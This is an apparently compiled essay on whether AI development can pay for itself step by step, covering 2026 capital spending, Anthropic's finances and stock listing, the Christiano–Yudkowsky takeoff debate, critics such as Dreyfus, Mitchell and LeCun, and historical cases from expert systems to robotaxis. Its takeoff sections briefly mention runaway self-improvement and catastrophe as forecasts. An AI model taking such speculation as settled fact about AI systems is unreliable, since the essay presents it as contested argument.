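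The largest technology companies plan to spend far more than any AI developer earns. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, 77% more than the year before, by the Financial Times' count after their first-quarter results. That is about six times what Anthropic and OpenAI together would earn in a year at their autumn rate. But the data centres it pays for also run search engines, advertising and other firms' software, and they will last for several years. Adding developers' compute contracts to this total would count some money twice, since the contracts help pay for the data centres.

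Smaller owners of chips have fewer resources to cover losses. CoreWeave, which rents computing to AI developers, increased its revenue by 168% to $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but still lost $709 million, according to CNA's *Anthropic's slide tests Wall Street's lofty bets on future AI profits*. It plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment this year, more than twice its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

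### Who paid for the unprofitable years

Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) recall in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* that there was practically no market for language models when Anthropic began in 2021. Its first large investors were individuals with an unusual interest in where AI was heading. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on the dangers of AI, led a round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led one in 2022.

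Companies that sell computing invested next. Amazon had put about $8 billion into Anthropic by early 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI* (2025). By the time of the prospectus, Amazon's total was about $18 billion and Google's about $23 billion. Both companies had profits from other businesses and could expect Anthropic to spend much of the money at their data centres. Microsoft had a similar role at OpenAI. Republic World's *OpenAI Financials Leaked* (2026) reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft about $17.2 billion in 2025, half of OpenAI's costs.

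Ordinary institutional investors began investing in large numbers once AI companies had revenue. When Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, its annual revenue run rate was already $5 billion. The investors included Singapore's and Qatar's sovereign wealth funds and a Canadian teachers' pension plan, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025). The following spring, Anthropic raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

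Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion to reach its first profitable quarter. OpenAI's operating losses for 2024 and 2025 total $29.7 billion. Both sums are enormous for a start-up, but Amazon or Google could have paid either out of other income. Anthropic and OpenAI also had some revenue at every stage after 2023, because they sold each model while building the next. Investors covered the costs that revenue didn't.

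### Putting a price on AGI in a contract

The $100 billion profit threshold for AGI that the press reported in 2024 came from an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. Reaching AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, so a high threshold protected Microsoft.

The figure was reportedly the most that OpenAI's early investors could receive under its old structure, so it is a limit on payouts, not an estimate of what human-level AI would be worth. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025 and was far from reaching that limit.

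OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms in October 2025. A panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified such a claim, and would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel did so earlier. A finding that OpenAI had built AGI would therefore benefit OpenAI financially at Microsoft's expense, which is presumably why neither company would make that decision.

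### What a share price can reveal

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. Private share sales to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC raised another $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal. The total reached $119.5 billion after the banks that ran the sale used their option to buy more shares (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*).

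The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) values Anthropic at $1.27 trillion after the first day, or $1.75 trillion including shares that employees and others have yet to receive. Investors with very different beliefs about human-level AI can arrive at the same price, so the price alone doesn't show how likely they think it is. An investor who is certain that Anthropic will be an ordinary, very successful software company worth $1.5 trillion would pay $1.5 trillion. Another might see a 5% chance that it builds human-level AI and is worth $20 trillion, and a 95% chance that it ends up worth $500 billion. The second investor would also pay about $1.5 trillion.

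Morningstar's analysts reached a similar value, $92 a share, without assuming human-level AI. They assume that Anthropic's yearly revenue will grow nearly sevenfold in five years. That would take it from about $35 billion over the past year to roughly $250 billion, or 0.4% of the $59 trillion that the world's workers earn. A very good assistant that is clearly below human level could plausibly bring in that much. Their estimates for other scenarios range from $25 to $188 a share.

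Investors who believe in human-level AI also have reasons not to pay more for an AI company's shares. Competition could push profits towards zero, and governments might tax them heavily or take control of the technology. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the company's legal form requires it to weigh the public benefit against shareholders' returns. Shares are a claim only on what a company is able and willing to pay out, which may be a small part of what human-level AI is worth to society.

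The price has also moved too much to be a reliable measure of anyone's forecast. It rose by about half in eight days, from about $80.50 on 25 November to a close of $121.04 on 3 December. The odds of human-level AI are unlikely to have risen that much in that time.

A high valuation lets a company raise a lot of money by selling a small share of itself. Anthropic sold about 5% of itself in the public offering and received seven times its combined operating losses for 2023 to 2025. Together with its earlier cash, it now has about $250 billion. With no customers, that would pay for its committed compute, but not its staff, for about two and a half years. A developer in that position could survive a fairly long run of models that don't sell, if its shareholders and founders still wanted to continue.

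### The bubble dispute

Many investors suspect that some of the money behind AI is circulating among the same companies. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion more in sales, its share price rises, and it can afford to invest again. Both companies look larger even though no outside customer has paid for anything.

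Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, rent computing to it, resell its models and compete with it. Customers who bought Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Most of its important suppliers bought shares in the private sale.

Debt adds to the danger. In one arrangement, a company set up for the deal borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom promises to cover the lenders' losses. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion on the day of the prospectus. If Anthropic couldn't pay the rent, the losses would fall on companies whose sales depend on AI developers buying more chips.

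Some of the billions Amazon invested in Anthropic can return to Amazon as cloud sales, but they don't directly raise Anthropic's sales, because an investment doesn't count as revenue. The marketplaces pass on payments from other businesses and keep a fee. Anthropic's five largest customers, which it doesn't name, accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Even if all five were investors buying only to support the company, revenue from its other customers would be about ten times its total revenue a year earlier.

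The investors' money is also too little to sustain these circular deals for long. Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic and may add up to $15 billion, but Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion. Google has invested or promised $43 billion, and Anthropic has committed to pay it at least $114.5 billion. Anthropic has to get most of what it owes from other sources, which weakens the claim that the deals are circular but makes the commitments look more worrying.

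Some of the genuine revenue may not last. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. Rivals who pay for Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation, would add to sales now and reduce them later. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that many customers have no long-term contract and could stop paying at any time. These customers will presumably stay only if the models are worth more to them than the price.

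OpenAI has also cut prices for its cheaper models and told investors that it may do so again. Troy Hooper of the financial news service Mergermarket told Reuters that technological breakthroughs "don't automatically translate into attractive returns on capital". Gavin Ezekowitz of BFA Global Investors, quoted by Moran (2026) in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, is more hopeful. He thinks the falling share prices of chip and infrastructure companies could mean that investors are moving from funding compute at any cost to judging what it produces.

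AI shares could be overpriced even if every model so far has earned back its cost, because share prices depend on future revenue growth. If investors became unwilling to put in more money, OpenAI would have to cut research almost at once, assuming its costs still resemble those of 2025. Anthropic's sales in 2026 have roughly covered its current research, so it would first have trouble paying for the compute it has already ordered for later years.

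## Arguments for and against a path of small steps

No one can tell from company accounts whether AI systems will keep earning money all the way to human-level AI, because that depends on machines that don't exist yet. People have mostly argued about it from general premises instead. The best-known dispute is between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. They debated "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming power, because a sudden takeoff would leave little time to prepare. Their premises also bear on whether each step toward human-level AI would produce something people would buy.

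### The slightly worse version

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued as follows:

1. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely intelligent one.
2. The slightly worse AI would speed up economic growth almost as much and give its owners almost as much military power.
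3. Therefore AI will transform the world before extremely intelligent AI exists.

Christiano turned the conclusion into a forecast that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog account of the dispute, output now doubles roughly every 25 years, or grows a little under 3% a year. So Christiano's "slow" takeoff would mean far faster growth than the world economy has ever had. According to the same account, he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

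The same essay also gives a financial version of the argument. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much for an AI that would merely transform the world, because the owner would get six months of "absurd profits". Suppose the final system costs $200 billion and the earlier one $100 billion. If the earlier one makes $20 billion a month for those six months, it brings in $120 billion and more than pays for itself. If customers adopt it so slowly that it makes only $5 billion a month, it loses $70 billion, and a developer might do better to skip it. The argument therefore depends on buyers being able to put a new system to use within months. Christiano expected deployment times to shorten gradually as AI became stronger.

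In a written exchange in September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed these premises. Yudkowsky accepted that a technology nearly always has a precursor but denied that the precursor must be nearly as useful. He pointed out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower. Nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. Yudkowsky chose these examples because they fit, so they can't show how often technologies develop this way. Finding that out would require a count of past cases.

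He also doubted that the worse version attracts the investment. He argued that people can always find a precursor in hindsight, but that a later, more exciting result persuades a board to spend $100 million on scaling up. Anthropic's funding partly fits both accounts, since its large institutional investors waited for revenue from weaker models but its first investors didn't.

Even a very capable system might earn little if obstacles outside the technology limit its use. Yudkowsky pointed out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day barely helps when approval takes up most of the time, and that regulators could keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the software was ready. He expected research prototypes to be much more advanced than anything on sale. If he is right, the first human-level AI will be a prototype that nobody has bought. Sales of earlier systems could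 still have paid for it, but the incremental path would fail if several generations in a row stayed in the laboratory.

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives an economic reply to arguments about thresholds. Suppose guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres a second, while extra speed below that level adds only a little. Manufacturers who can now reach 100 metres a second will spend more and more on the faster gun, until it costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. Speed jumps when they succeed, but value for money hardly changes.

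This reply gives a reason not to expect a sudden windfall at the threshold. It doesn't support the incremental path, though, because the manufacturers in the example gain almost no extra sales between 100 and 500 metres a second. They have to fund that work with sales of the old gun or money from investors. If AI had a similar threshold, competition could remove the windfall without making the steps before the threshold profitable.

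Another reason Christiano expected few sudden jumps was that he thought huge sums would have gone into every relevant technology by the time AI was close to transforming the economy. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for Go and other board games, improved greatly on earlier ones, but he argued that an area is easier to improve when few people have spent money on it. Elsewhere in Yudkowsky and Christiano, he said that in large industries such as machine learning, small ideas rarely have big effects without a lot of further work. These arguments make a cheap, decisive trick less likely but don't rule one out, and heavy spending also pays for more people to look for tricks.

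### When improvement feeds on itself

Christiano's essay also argued that before there is AI that is great at improving AI, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky objected that a small difference can have a very large effect when improvements build on one another, and gave the example of a nuclear reactor. Each generation of neutrons in a reactor produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the size of one generation divided by the size of the one before. After 10,000 generations, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to practically none if the factor is 0.999, but grow to about 22 million if it is 1.001. AI that improves AI might have a similar threshold, above which each improvement leads to more than one further improvement.

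In the conversation that followed, Christiano imagined a system that doubles the speed of the whole field, followed by perhaps another doubling six months later and a third three months after that. If the intervals keep halving, all the doublings after the first fit into 12 months. So even his gradual version ends very abruptly, and a developer would barely have time to sell one system before the next was ready. By then that might not matter to the developer, because each system would be valuable mainly for building the next one.

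Yudkowsky asked what would happen if a human gatekeeper, such as a journal editor, limited the speed of the whole field. Christiano answered that only the improvement in overall output counts, given the bottlenecks that actually exist. He said he would have been wrong if those bottlenecks prevented the field from ever doubling its speed. He also thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people first refused to use AI to speed up AI research and later changed their minds.

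### Evolution as evidence for both sides

In evolution, a change that makes animals worse at surviving and reproducing usually disappears, whatever it might have led to later. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so a bigger brain without any advantage would have been a burden. Evolution nevertheless produced human intelligence, so there is at least one path to human-level intelligence on which each step that added a burden also brought enough immediate benefit to outweigh it. Moravec's four generations of robots, from lizard to human, were meant to follow a similar path.

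But evolution favoured those steps because they helped animals reproduce, while a developer needs customers. A better memory for which neighbours can be trusted might help an ape a great deal, yet it is hard to see who would buy a machine with that ability and little else. Good's lizard machine had the same problem. Evolution also took hundreds of millions of years, far longer than investors would wait for a return. The argument makes it plausible that general intelligence can develop in stages, but it doesn't show how much customers would pay for each stage.

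Yudkowsky uses the same history against the path:

1. A chimpanzee's brain has nearly the same design as a human's.
2. Humans build nuclear plants and spaceships, and chimpanzees don't get a tenth of the way to either.
3. Therefore a small change in the design of a mind can greatly increase what it can do, and AI developers may come across such a change before weaker systems have had much economic effect.

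*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* gives a rough timescale for such a jump. The human line separated from the chimpanzees' about seven million years ago, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of AI's history is about one year. The comparison is forced, as the post acknowledges. If it held, a company with as much cash as Anthropic could easily fund the year without new revenue, so the jump would threaten the smoothness of the path much more than its funding.

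Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. Their way of life depended little on such abilities, so simple changes that would have made them much better inventors could go unused for millions of years. AI developers select for usefulness, so they would make similar changes to AI as soon as they could find them. The blog account compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales jump from nothing to millions, but a company that cared about profit would have done so much sooner.

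Yudkowsky agreed that progress should look at least somewhat different when people aim for generality. But he thought humans prove that some designs generalise very widely, because a brain selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be capable of nuclear engineering. He saw no reason developers couldn't find such a design while regulators were still deciding whether to approve more limited systems.

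A comment on the forum question *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* narrows the disagreement to whether AI developers would overlook simple changes like these. Such changes almost certainly existed for animals, or humans wouldn't have evolved. Developers probably overlook some, but unlike natural selection, thousands of researchers have strong financial reasons to look for them. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo critiques Christiano's answer, but the critique moved him only slightly towards a very fast takeoff.

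The human advantage may also come less from individual brains than Yudkowsky assumes. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls the gap in understanding and technology a "zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated", and lists symbolic language first among its causes. Language lets people share and accumulate what they learn. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, stresses that nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and that evolution passes on only slight changes in inherited traits. Humans escaped this limit once they could hand down knowledge, but AI developers never faced it because they already train models on a large part of what people have written.

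A single historical case with several possible explanations is little to base a forecast on. Products on sale today offer more direct evidence. Language models became useful for many kinds of work while they were still clearly below human level, as Christiano expected of systems that people design to be useful. But in 2021 Yudkowsky described the generality of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as "weirdly shallow", and thought a deeper kind might arrive separately.

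### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, argued that AI researchers assume their programs lie on a continuum with human intelligence at the far end, so that any improvement counts as progress towards it. He called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The objection applies even if every AI product so far has been profitable.

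In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applied the argument to modern systems. She argued that success on a narrow task shows only that a machine can do that task, and that the obstacle to going further has repeatedly been common sense, the everyday knowledge that people rarely put into words. She concluded that even an impressive system, such as a champion chess program or a fluent text generator, isn't necessarily a step towards general intelligence.

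AAAI (2025), a survey and panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers, makes a related argument in its chapter on embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body. It argues that text leaves out the mundane knowledge that writers assume their readers share, and that watching videos doesn't fill the gap because a passive observer never learns what its own actions would do. The chapter nonetheless finds no "intrinsic obstacles" to building embodied machines with human-level performance, and allows that a body may not be strictly necessary for learning about causes.

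One reply to Dreyfus and Mitchell is that frontier models are no longer narrow. A chess program can't translate a letter, but one language model can translate, write software and summarise a contract, and newer models have mostly improved at all three. This is some evidence that usefulness and generality are increasing together. The evidence is weaker for tasks with little training data, such as running a small business for a year, where the lack of common sense that Mitchell describes might still matter.

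The comparison with the moon also doesn't separate the method from its funding. Even if language models can't lead to human-level AI, just as climbing a tree can't lead to the moon, a company can spend its income from them on a quite different method. Progress by small useful steps can continue through this change as long as the new systems are worth buying by the time income from the old ones runs out. If the new method needs ten years of research first, there will be a period without useful new products, and Dreyfus's objection becomes a problem of how to fund the research.

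Critics have proposed many things that current methods might lack. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* collected published arguments of this kind but excluded claims that a machine would lack inner experience. That exclusion seems right for the economic question, since employers would pay for a machine's work whether or not it had inner experience.

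### Parts that earn nothing until they are combined

Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, has argued that real progress towards it may be invisible. In his view, a general mind consists of several parts, such as perception, memory and reasoning, that compensate for one another's weaknesses, which he calls "cognitive synergy". If one part is missing, the others do little, and a program built for a single task will beat the unfinished mind on almost any test. So a project could be most of the way to a general mind without good test results or customers.

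For example, suppose a task succeeds only if ten parts all work, and each works half the time. Researchers then improve the parts one by one until each works 95% of the time.

| Parts improved | Chance that the task succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Five | 2.4% |
| Nine | 32% |
| All ten | 60% |

After half the work, the system still fails about 98 times in 100. An investor can't easily distinguish it from a project that will never succeed. That difficulty is arguably a bigger problem for funding than the lack of revenue. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress* compares an unfinished system like this to half a word processor.

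But people can often supply the missing parts. If a person does the work of the five unimproved parts without error, the same half-finished system succeeds 77% of the time, and the five improvements are worth paying for. Most AI products have worked this way so far, with a programmer or lawyer checking the output and doing what the model can't. AI Impacts argues that new technology can usually complement people, though with some loss of efficiency. Its exception is a computer that reacts very quickly but can't drive safely, because it can't make a human driver react faster.

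Goertzel had in mind a system that combines separately designed components. Frontier language models came mostly from training large networks on huge amounts of data, and they became useful well before they had all the abilities human-level AI needs. His argument therefore describes the last few years poorly. It could still describe the final steps to human-level AI, if employers can't leave a system unsupervised until it has, for example, both a dependable long-term memory and a sense of when it is wrong, and neither is much use without the other.

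### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a path that doesn't require a general mind. He called it comprehensive AI services. In his account, companies develop separate, specialized systems for work such as translation, engineering design and medical diagnosis, each with its own customers. Some of these services develop other services. As the range grows, the services together can do any task that people want done, including creating new services.

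His argument rests on two premises, that each service is worth building for its own sake and that AI can take over the development of new ones. He concludes that the economy can get the full range of abilities without anybody building a single agent that has them all and pursues its own goals. For a developer, this is close to an ideal incremental path because each service is useful before the last component exists.

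Drexler's services would count as human-level AI if together they could do nearly all the work people do, as well and as cheaply, including the cost of connecting the services. The definition doesn't require one machine to do everything, but it does require the services to handle the work between tasks. A manager who gives an assistant a vague problem expects her to work out which tasks it involves, do them in a sensible order and notice when the plan has stopped making sense. If people still have to choose the services, connect them and check the results, a large part of human work remains, and the services fall short of human-level AI.

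Developers have so far built something between separate services and a general agent. They train one general model to spread its cost over many uses, and customers give it limited jobs. Customers will also pay more for a system that needs less supervision, which gives developers a reason to combine services into agents whether or not those agents are needed. Drexler shows that a path without a general agent is possible, but the incentives may not keep the industry on it.

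### How researchers divide

The AAAI survey is the best-known attempt to find out how many AI researchers think current methods are enough. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Decoder reports that 53% of the 475 participants were from North America. According to a forum post by van der Weij, 67% worked in academia and 19% at companies, so people who work closely with the largest models were a small minority.

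Fewer than 475 people may have answered this question, because participants chose which of the report's 17 themes to respond to. Only 31% chose embodied AI, for example. If the same share chose the AGI theme, about 147 people answered, and the margin of sampling error would be around 7 percentage points either way, which is too small to overturn the majority. Self-selection could matter more, since people with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to choose that theme.

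The result is also less relevant to the incremental path than it seems, because a researcher who expects human-level AI from larger models plus one new idea could truthfully answer that scaling alone is unlikely to work. TechFinitive's *Today's large language models may never be good enough* repeats a remark by Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the report, that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had plateaued. Developers have since got much of their improvement from training models to reason and to act as agents. Whether that counts as scaling current approaches depends partly on definitions.

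Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI panel, expects any AGI to combine neural networks with structured reasoning, according to IBM's *Beyond big models*. She cited failures at simple arithmetic as an example of what deep learning lacks. That example quickly became outdated, which shows the risk of basing her general claim on what current models can't do, though it doesn't refute the claim.

A later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked a panel of experts in April and May 2026 about dates instead of methods. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert put AGI's arrival at 2050. Experts can evidently doubt that current methods will suffice and still expect the field to reach AGI.

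Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and Meta's former chief AI scientist, is the most prominent researcher to reject the current method outright. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported his view that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks human-level AI is possible but wants to reach it through "world models", which learn to predict how the world will change and what an action would do. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that works on such models.

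One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and if each piece has an independent chance e of making the answer wrong, the chance that all n pieces are correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1%, an answer of 100 pieces is correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 pieces almost never. This calculation holds only if errors are independent and permanent, and they aren't, because a model can notice a mistake, run a test and try again. Models now complete much longer tasks than a constant error rate of this size would allow.

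LeCun's other argument is about data. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes through the eyes as a large language model gets from all its training text. Since the child learns how objects behave by seeing them and the model gets only descriptions, he concludes that text can't be enough. Bytes are a crude measure, because much of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before. Developers also now train models on images and video. Still, the slow progress of household robots supports this argument better than the progress of software agents supports his argument about errors. If he is right only about physical work, revenue from language models could still fund research into the systems that replace them.

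### What each view predicts

These views lead to different expectations about what will happen before human-level AI arrives.

| View | What one should see on the way | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Each generation somewhat more useful than the last; investment and revenue rising to trillions of dollars; a four-year doubling of world output | Human-level AI arriving while AI's economic effect is still small |
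| Yudkowsky | Ordinary economic growth until an abrupt change; prototypes far ahead of products | Years of very fast growth with AI that can't yet do most work |
| Dreyfus and Mitchell | Profitable products that stall where common sense is needed | The same line of models becoming reliable at unfamiliar, open-ended work |
| Goertzel | Weak results from unfinished general systems, then a sudden gain when the parts work together | Steady gains from partial systems all the way |
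| Drexler | Services covering more and more tasks, including the creation of new services | Some work staying out of reach until a single general agent exists |
| LeCun | Language models stalling short of human level; world models overtaking them | Language models doing most human work, including physical work |

A doubling of world output would take a long time to observe, and much of Yudkowsky's forecast could be confirmed only by the catastrophe he fears. His 2021 exchange with Christiano also covered AI investment and revenue, which can be checked sooner. Christiano guessed that the world was then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development. He expected investment to reach something like trillions, largely in the hope of future profit, with revenue probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Four technology companies'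 capital expenditure for 2026 is about $725 billion, and although not all of it is for AI, it is a large move towards the investment Christiano expected. The AI developers' revenue is still in the tens of billions, far below the trillions he thought probable.

Technical results are harder to judge as evidence for either side. In a later conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought this result, if true, might flatly contradict Christiano's view, because DeepMind had already put substantial effort into the same problem. He added that he was having trouble finding out how many frames DeepMind's own program would have needed, a number required to measure the size of the jump.

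## Historical cases: when useful products led further and when they did not

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued mostly from examples outside AI, such as the Wright brothers' Flyer and the chimpanzee's brain. AI's own commercial history offers closer comparisons. For each case, it helps to ask who paid for the work, whether the product made money, and whether it led towards more general systems.

### Expert systems

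An expert system applies if-then rules to a narrow problem. Its builders write the rules after interviewing specialists. The best-known commercial expert system was XCON, originally called R1, which configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose from hundreds of components, so some orders lacked an essential part or combined parts that wouldn't work together. Before XCON, employees checked every order by hand, and DEC had failed several times to automate the job with ordinary programs.

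John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, offered to try rules instead. He recalls in *The Formative Years* that the manager responsible wanted to believe him, but not enough to provide funding. McDermott built a prototype with about 250 rules in three months of work, and DEC then agreed to pay. By September 1979 the program had 750 rules. In a test on 50 real orders it made 12 mistakes, most of them at a finer level of detail than DEC's own staff worked out. This took less than a year of one person's work, although the programming language came from research that the American military agency DARPA had funded.

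By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the savings at $25 million a year. DEC claimed more than $40 million for XCON and a related system together, according to the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. DEC had an incentive to report high savings, but even $25 million a year is far more than the program cost to build.

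Keeping XCON running cost much more. Every new component needed new rules, and by the mid-1980s it had 2,500 rules. In *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account of AI at DEC, Polit called maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Assuming each cost $100,000 a year, the total was $5.9 million, so the systems probably still saved DEC more than they cost. But few companies could sustain that expense. A company with a tenth of DEC's orders and equally complicated products would have saved perhaps $2.5 million and needed nearly as many staff, because the number of rules depends on the products, not the number of orders.

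According to Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026), investors put around $1 billion into expert systems in 1985 alone. Some of the new companies sold "shells", which were reasoning programs without any rules in them. A shell could be used in many fields, but most of the cost lay in collecting the knowledge for each one, and customers wanted a finished system for their own industry. A second system therefore cost almost as much as the first, with few of the economies of scope that help language models. The systems were also unreliable near the limits of what their rules covered, and they often did only a small part of a job. For example, diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's day, so automating it didn't save doctors much time.

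The market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s. The technique survived as a feature inside other products, including Oracle's databases, but today's AI descends from statistical methods and neural networks, as Haigh explains in a later column for Communications of the ACM. Expert systems fit Dreyfus's objection well, since they were profitable but weren't a step towards general intelligence.

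The need for each project to pay for itself may have made this worse. One of DEC's AI groups had to get its money from other departments, and Polit wrote that this favoured quick results over longer work that could have supported many applications. But long-term funding alone wouldn't have been enough. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project, funded by an industrial consortium, to write down general everyday knowledge. He expected to need about 2,000 person-years before the program could learn the rest by reading. Cyc now has 30 million rules and still hasn't achieved what he hoped.

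### Chips for games and a method for translation

Computer games need simple arithmetic on millions of pixels at once, and neural networks need much the same arithmetic on their parameters. Players kept buying better graphics chips, and their purchases paid for the chips' development. Suppose, with invented figures, that designing a chip costs $500 million. That would be $50 each for ten million players, but $500,000 each for 1,000 neural network researchers.

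In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that made its graphics chips much easier to use for calculations other than graphics. Five years later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, in less than a week on two gaming cards that had sold for about $500 each. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Its win led much of the field to take up deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

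Games remained Nvidia's larger business until 2020, when its quarterly data-centre sales first exceeded its gaming sales. So customers with no interest in AI paid for chips that AI developers needed. By contrast, the specialised workstations of the expert systems boom sold in small numbers, and only to people who wrote AI programs. General-purpose machines, which had far more buyers, overtook them.

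Machine translation contributed a method rather than a component. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added a mechanism called attention to a translation network. It lets the network weigh how much each word of the original sentence matters for each word it writes. In 2017 *Attention Is All You Need*, by eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer. This network relies on attention and can process all the words of a training sentence at once instead of one after another, which suits graphics chips. The researchers tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French, where it beat earlier systems and needed much less computing to train.

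Nothing in the design was specific to translation. In 2018 OpenAI used it for GPT, a model that learned by predicting the next word of a text, and Google used it for BERT, which it added to its search engine a year later. Translation is thus a strong example of work on a useful product carrying over to general systems, but a weaker example of a product funding the next step, because most people use Google Translate for free and the money came from search advertising. Google also published the method, and much of the reward went to a competitor, OpenAI, which built its business on it.

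### Self-driving cars

A robotaxi saves a driver's wages only if nobody has to sit behind the wheel. If a car needs someone to take over once in 1,000 miles and the average trip is ten miles, 99% of trips need no takeover. But nobody knows in advance which trips will need one, so every car still needs a driver and the company saves nothing on wages. Better software lowers the risk without raising revenue until the company can remove the driver, and then the whole saving comes at once.

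Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009. Its project, now the Alphabet company Waymo, opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in 2020. Many competitors gave up. Uber handed its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora, in 2020. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, which General Motors controlled, dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended the company's permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year, after spending more than $10 billion.

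Waymo survived because Alphabet kept funding it and outside investors joined in. It raised about $11 billion from 2020 to 2024. In February 2026 it raised another $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, and in October it borrowed $5 billion, its first debt, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026).

Waymo's service has grown quickly since the cars became reliable enough. It provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). By October 2026 it provided more than 500,000 a week across 15 American metropolitan areas and was aiming for a million by the end of the year (TechCentral.ie, *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*). Crashes have increased as the fleet has grown. They tripled in Los Angeles County in 2025, though most were minor, and Waymo has reported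 fewer crashes per million miles each year since 2023 (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*, 2026).

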